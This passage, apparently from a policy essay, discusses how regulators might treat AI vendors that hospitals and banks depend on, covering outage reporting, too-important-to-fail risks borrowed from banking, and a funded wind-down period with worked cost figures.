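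Reports would gradually give regulators real figures to replace some of the 1-to-5 scores. But most outages last only a few hours, so regulators would learn little from the reports about losing a vendor for a month and would still need tests for that.

### Vendors that seem too important to fail

If a government lists a vendor as critical, people may conclude that it would never let the vendor collapse. The Basel Committee describes this problem in banking. When investors expect a government rescue, they have less reason to punish a bank for taking risks, so the bank can take more. The bank also gains an unfair advantage over smaller competitors, and taxpayers may have to pay for a rescue.

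The same could happen with AI. Lenders might charge a listed vendor less interest, which would help it build more data centers than its competitors. Keeping the list secret would not solve the problem, since everyone could still see which vendors hospitals and banks rely on. If 300 hospitals could not admit patients without a vendor, the government would probably rescue that vendor whether or not it was listed.

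Bank regulators require extra capital to make failure less likely, and plans for closing a failed bank in an orderly way to make failure less damaging. A regulator could similarly require a critical AI vendor to set aside enough money to keep its service running while customers leave. How long the service must run depends on how much time the slowest customers doing essential work need to leave. If the insurer needs sixty working days to hire and train readers, the service would have to run for about twelve weeks.

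Suppose this costs $3 million a day, or $252 million over 84 days. If customers keep paying and their fees cover two-thirds of the cost, the vendor needs to set aside the remaining $84 million. This is a lot for a small company, but it could be much cheaper than a public rescue.

Such a fund would protect customers from a vendor's bankruptcy, but not from a broken data center or an order to shut down a dangerous model. In those cases, customers need fallbacks they can start without the vendor's help.
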